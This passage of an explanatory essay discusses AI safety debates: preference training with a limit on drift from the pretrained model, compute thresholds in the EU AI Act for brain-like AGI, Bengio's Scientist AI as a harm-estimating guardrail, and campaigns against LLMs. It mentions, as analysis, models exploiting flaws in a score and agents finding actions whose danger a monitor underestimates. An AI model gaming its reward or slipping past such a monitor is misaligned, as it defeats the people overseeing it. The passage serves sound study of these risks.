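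**Training on human preferences.** The usual method limits how far the model can move from its pretrained version. Training aims to maximise

average score − β × distance from the pretrained model

where the distance measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and β sets the strength of the limit. Without a limit, an LLM may find nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" over and over. Byrnes points out that a brain-like system would have no decent pretrained version to stay close to. If developers used only gentle pressure, he thinks, it would never learn to do anything useful, and strong pressure would lead it to exploit flaws in the score. Greenblatt believes that preference training and the study of internals would both transfer straightforwardly. For preference training, he is probably right only if developers can also give the new system a good start through imitation.

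The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need a thousandth of that, or about 2 × 10²², which is 500 times below the threshold. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what it was running.

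Greenblatt puts a human lifetime of computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which is also well below the threshold. But he thinks early versions might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and would then need 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the threshold. The rule would cover those first systems but not the more efficient ones that followed. That could still give governments a warning, which Byrnes doesn't expect.

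### Choosing a safer successor

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants researchers to choose the next kind of AI for its safety. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without goals of its own. One part would produce theories that might explain the data. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true, and would stay uncertain when several theories fitted equally well.

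The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. This would be more flexible than a fixed list of rules, but people would still have to define harm. The estimates would also have to stay accurate when an agent searches through many actions, because it may find the ones whose danger the Scientist AI underestimates.

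A system without goals has no reason to seek power, which is a strong point in the proposal's favour, but it would be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, and use software to carry out the answers. Companies have a reason to do this because customers pay for agents. Scientist AI might also be less capable than its rivals if Byrnes is right that a powerful learner needs something like curiosity, which leads it to seek out new experience. Bengio's design is a promising way to make one system safer, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one.

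### When campaigns against LLMs help their replacements

Byrnes worries that campaigns to stop AI may help the people whose work he considers most dangerous. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who test new ideas on small models and publish the results. Campaigners talk mostly about LLMs, so these researchers can say they dislike LLMs too and present themselves as allies. He says nearly everyone he can think of in this kind of research already describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken.

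LeCun's slides partly fit the description. In them he promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. But he openly opposes calls to slow AI down, so he is hardly posing as an ally of the campaigners. Byrnes offers no evidence that a campaign has moved money or researchers from LLMs to rival approaches, and investors had an obvious commercial reason to put billions into rival start-ups.

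Campaigners also have a good reason to talk about LLMs. Byrnes imagines them replying that people warned about AGI in general terms for decades, and almost nobody listened until campaigners could point to chatbots. He has no real answer to this, and he doesn't think governments could realistically stop people from publishing research on small models. Campaigns could avoid some of the problem by opposing dangerous abilities in any kind of AI, though that would do little to stop a researcher with a few graphics cards.
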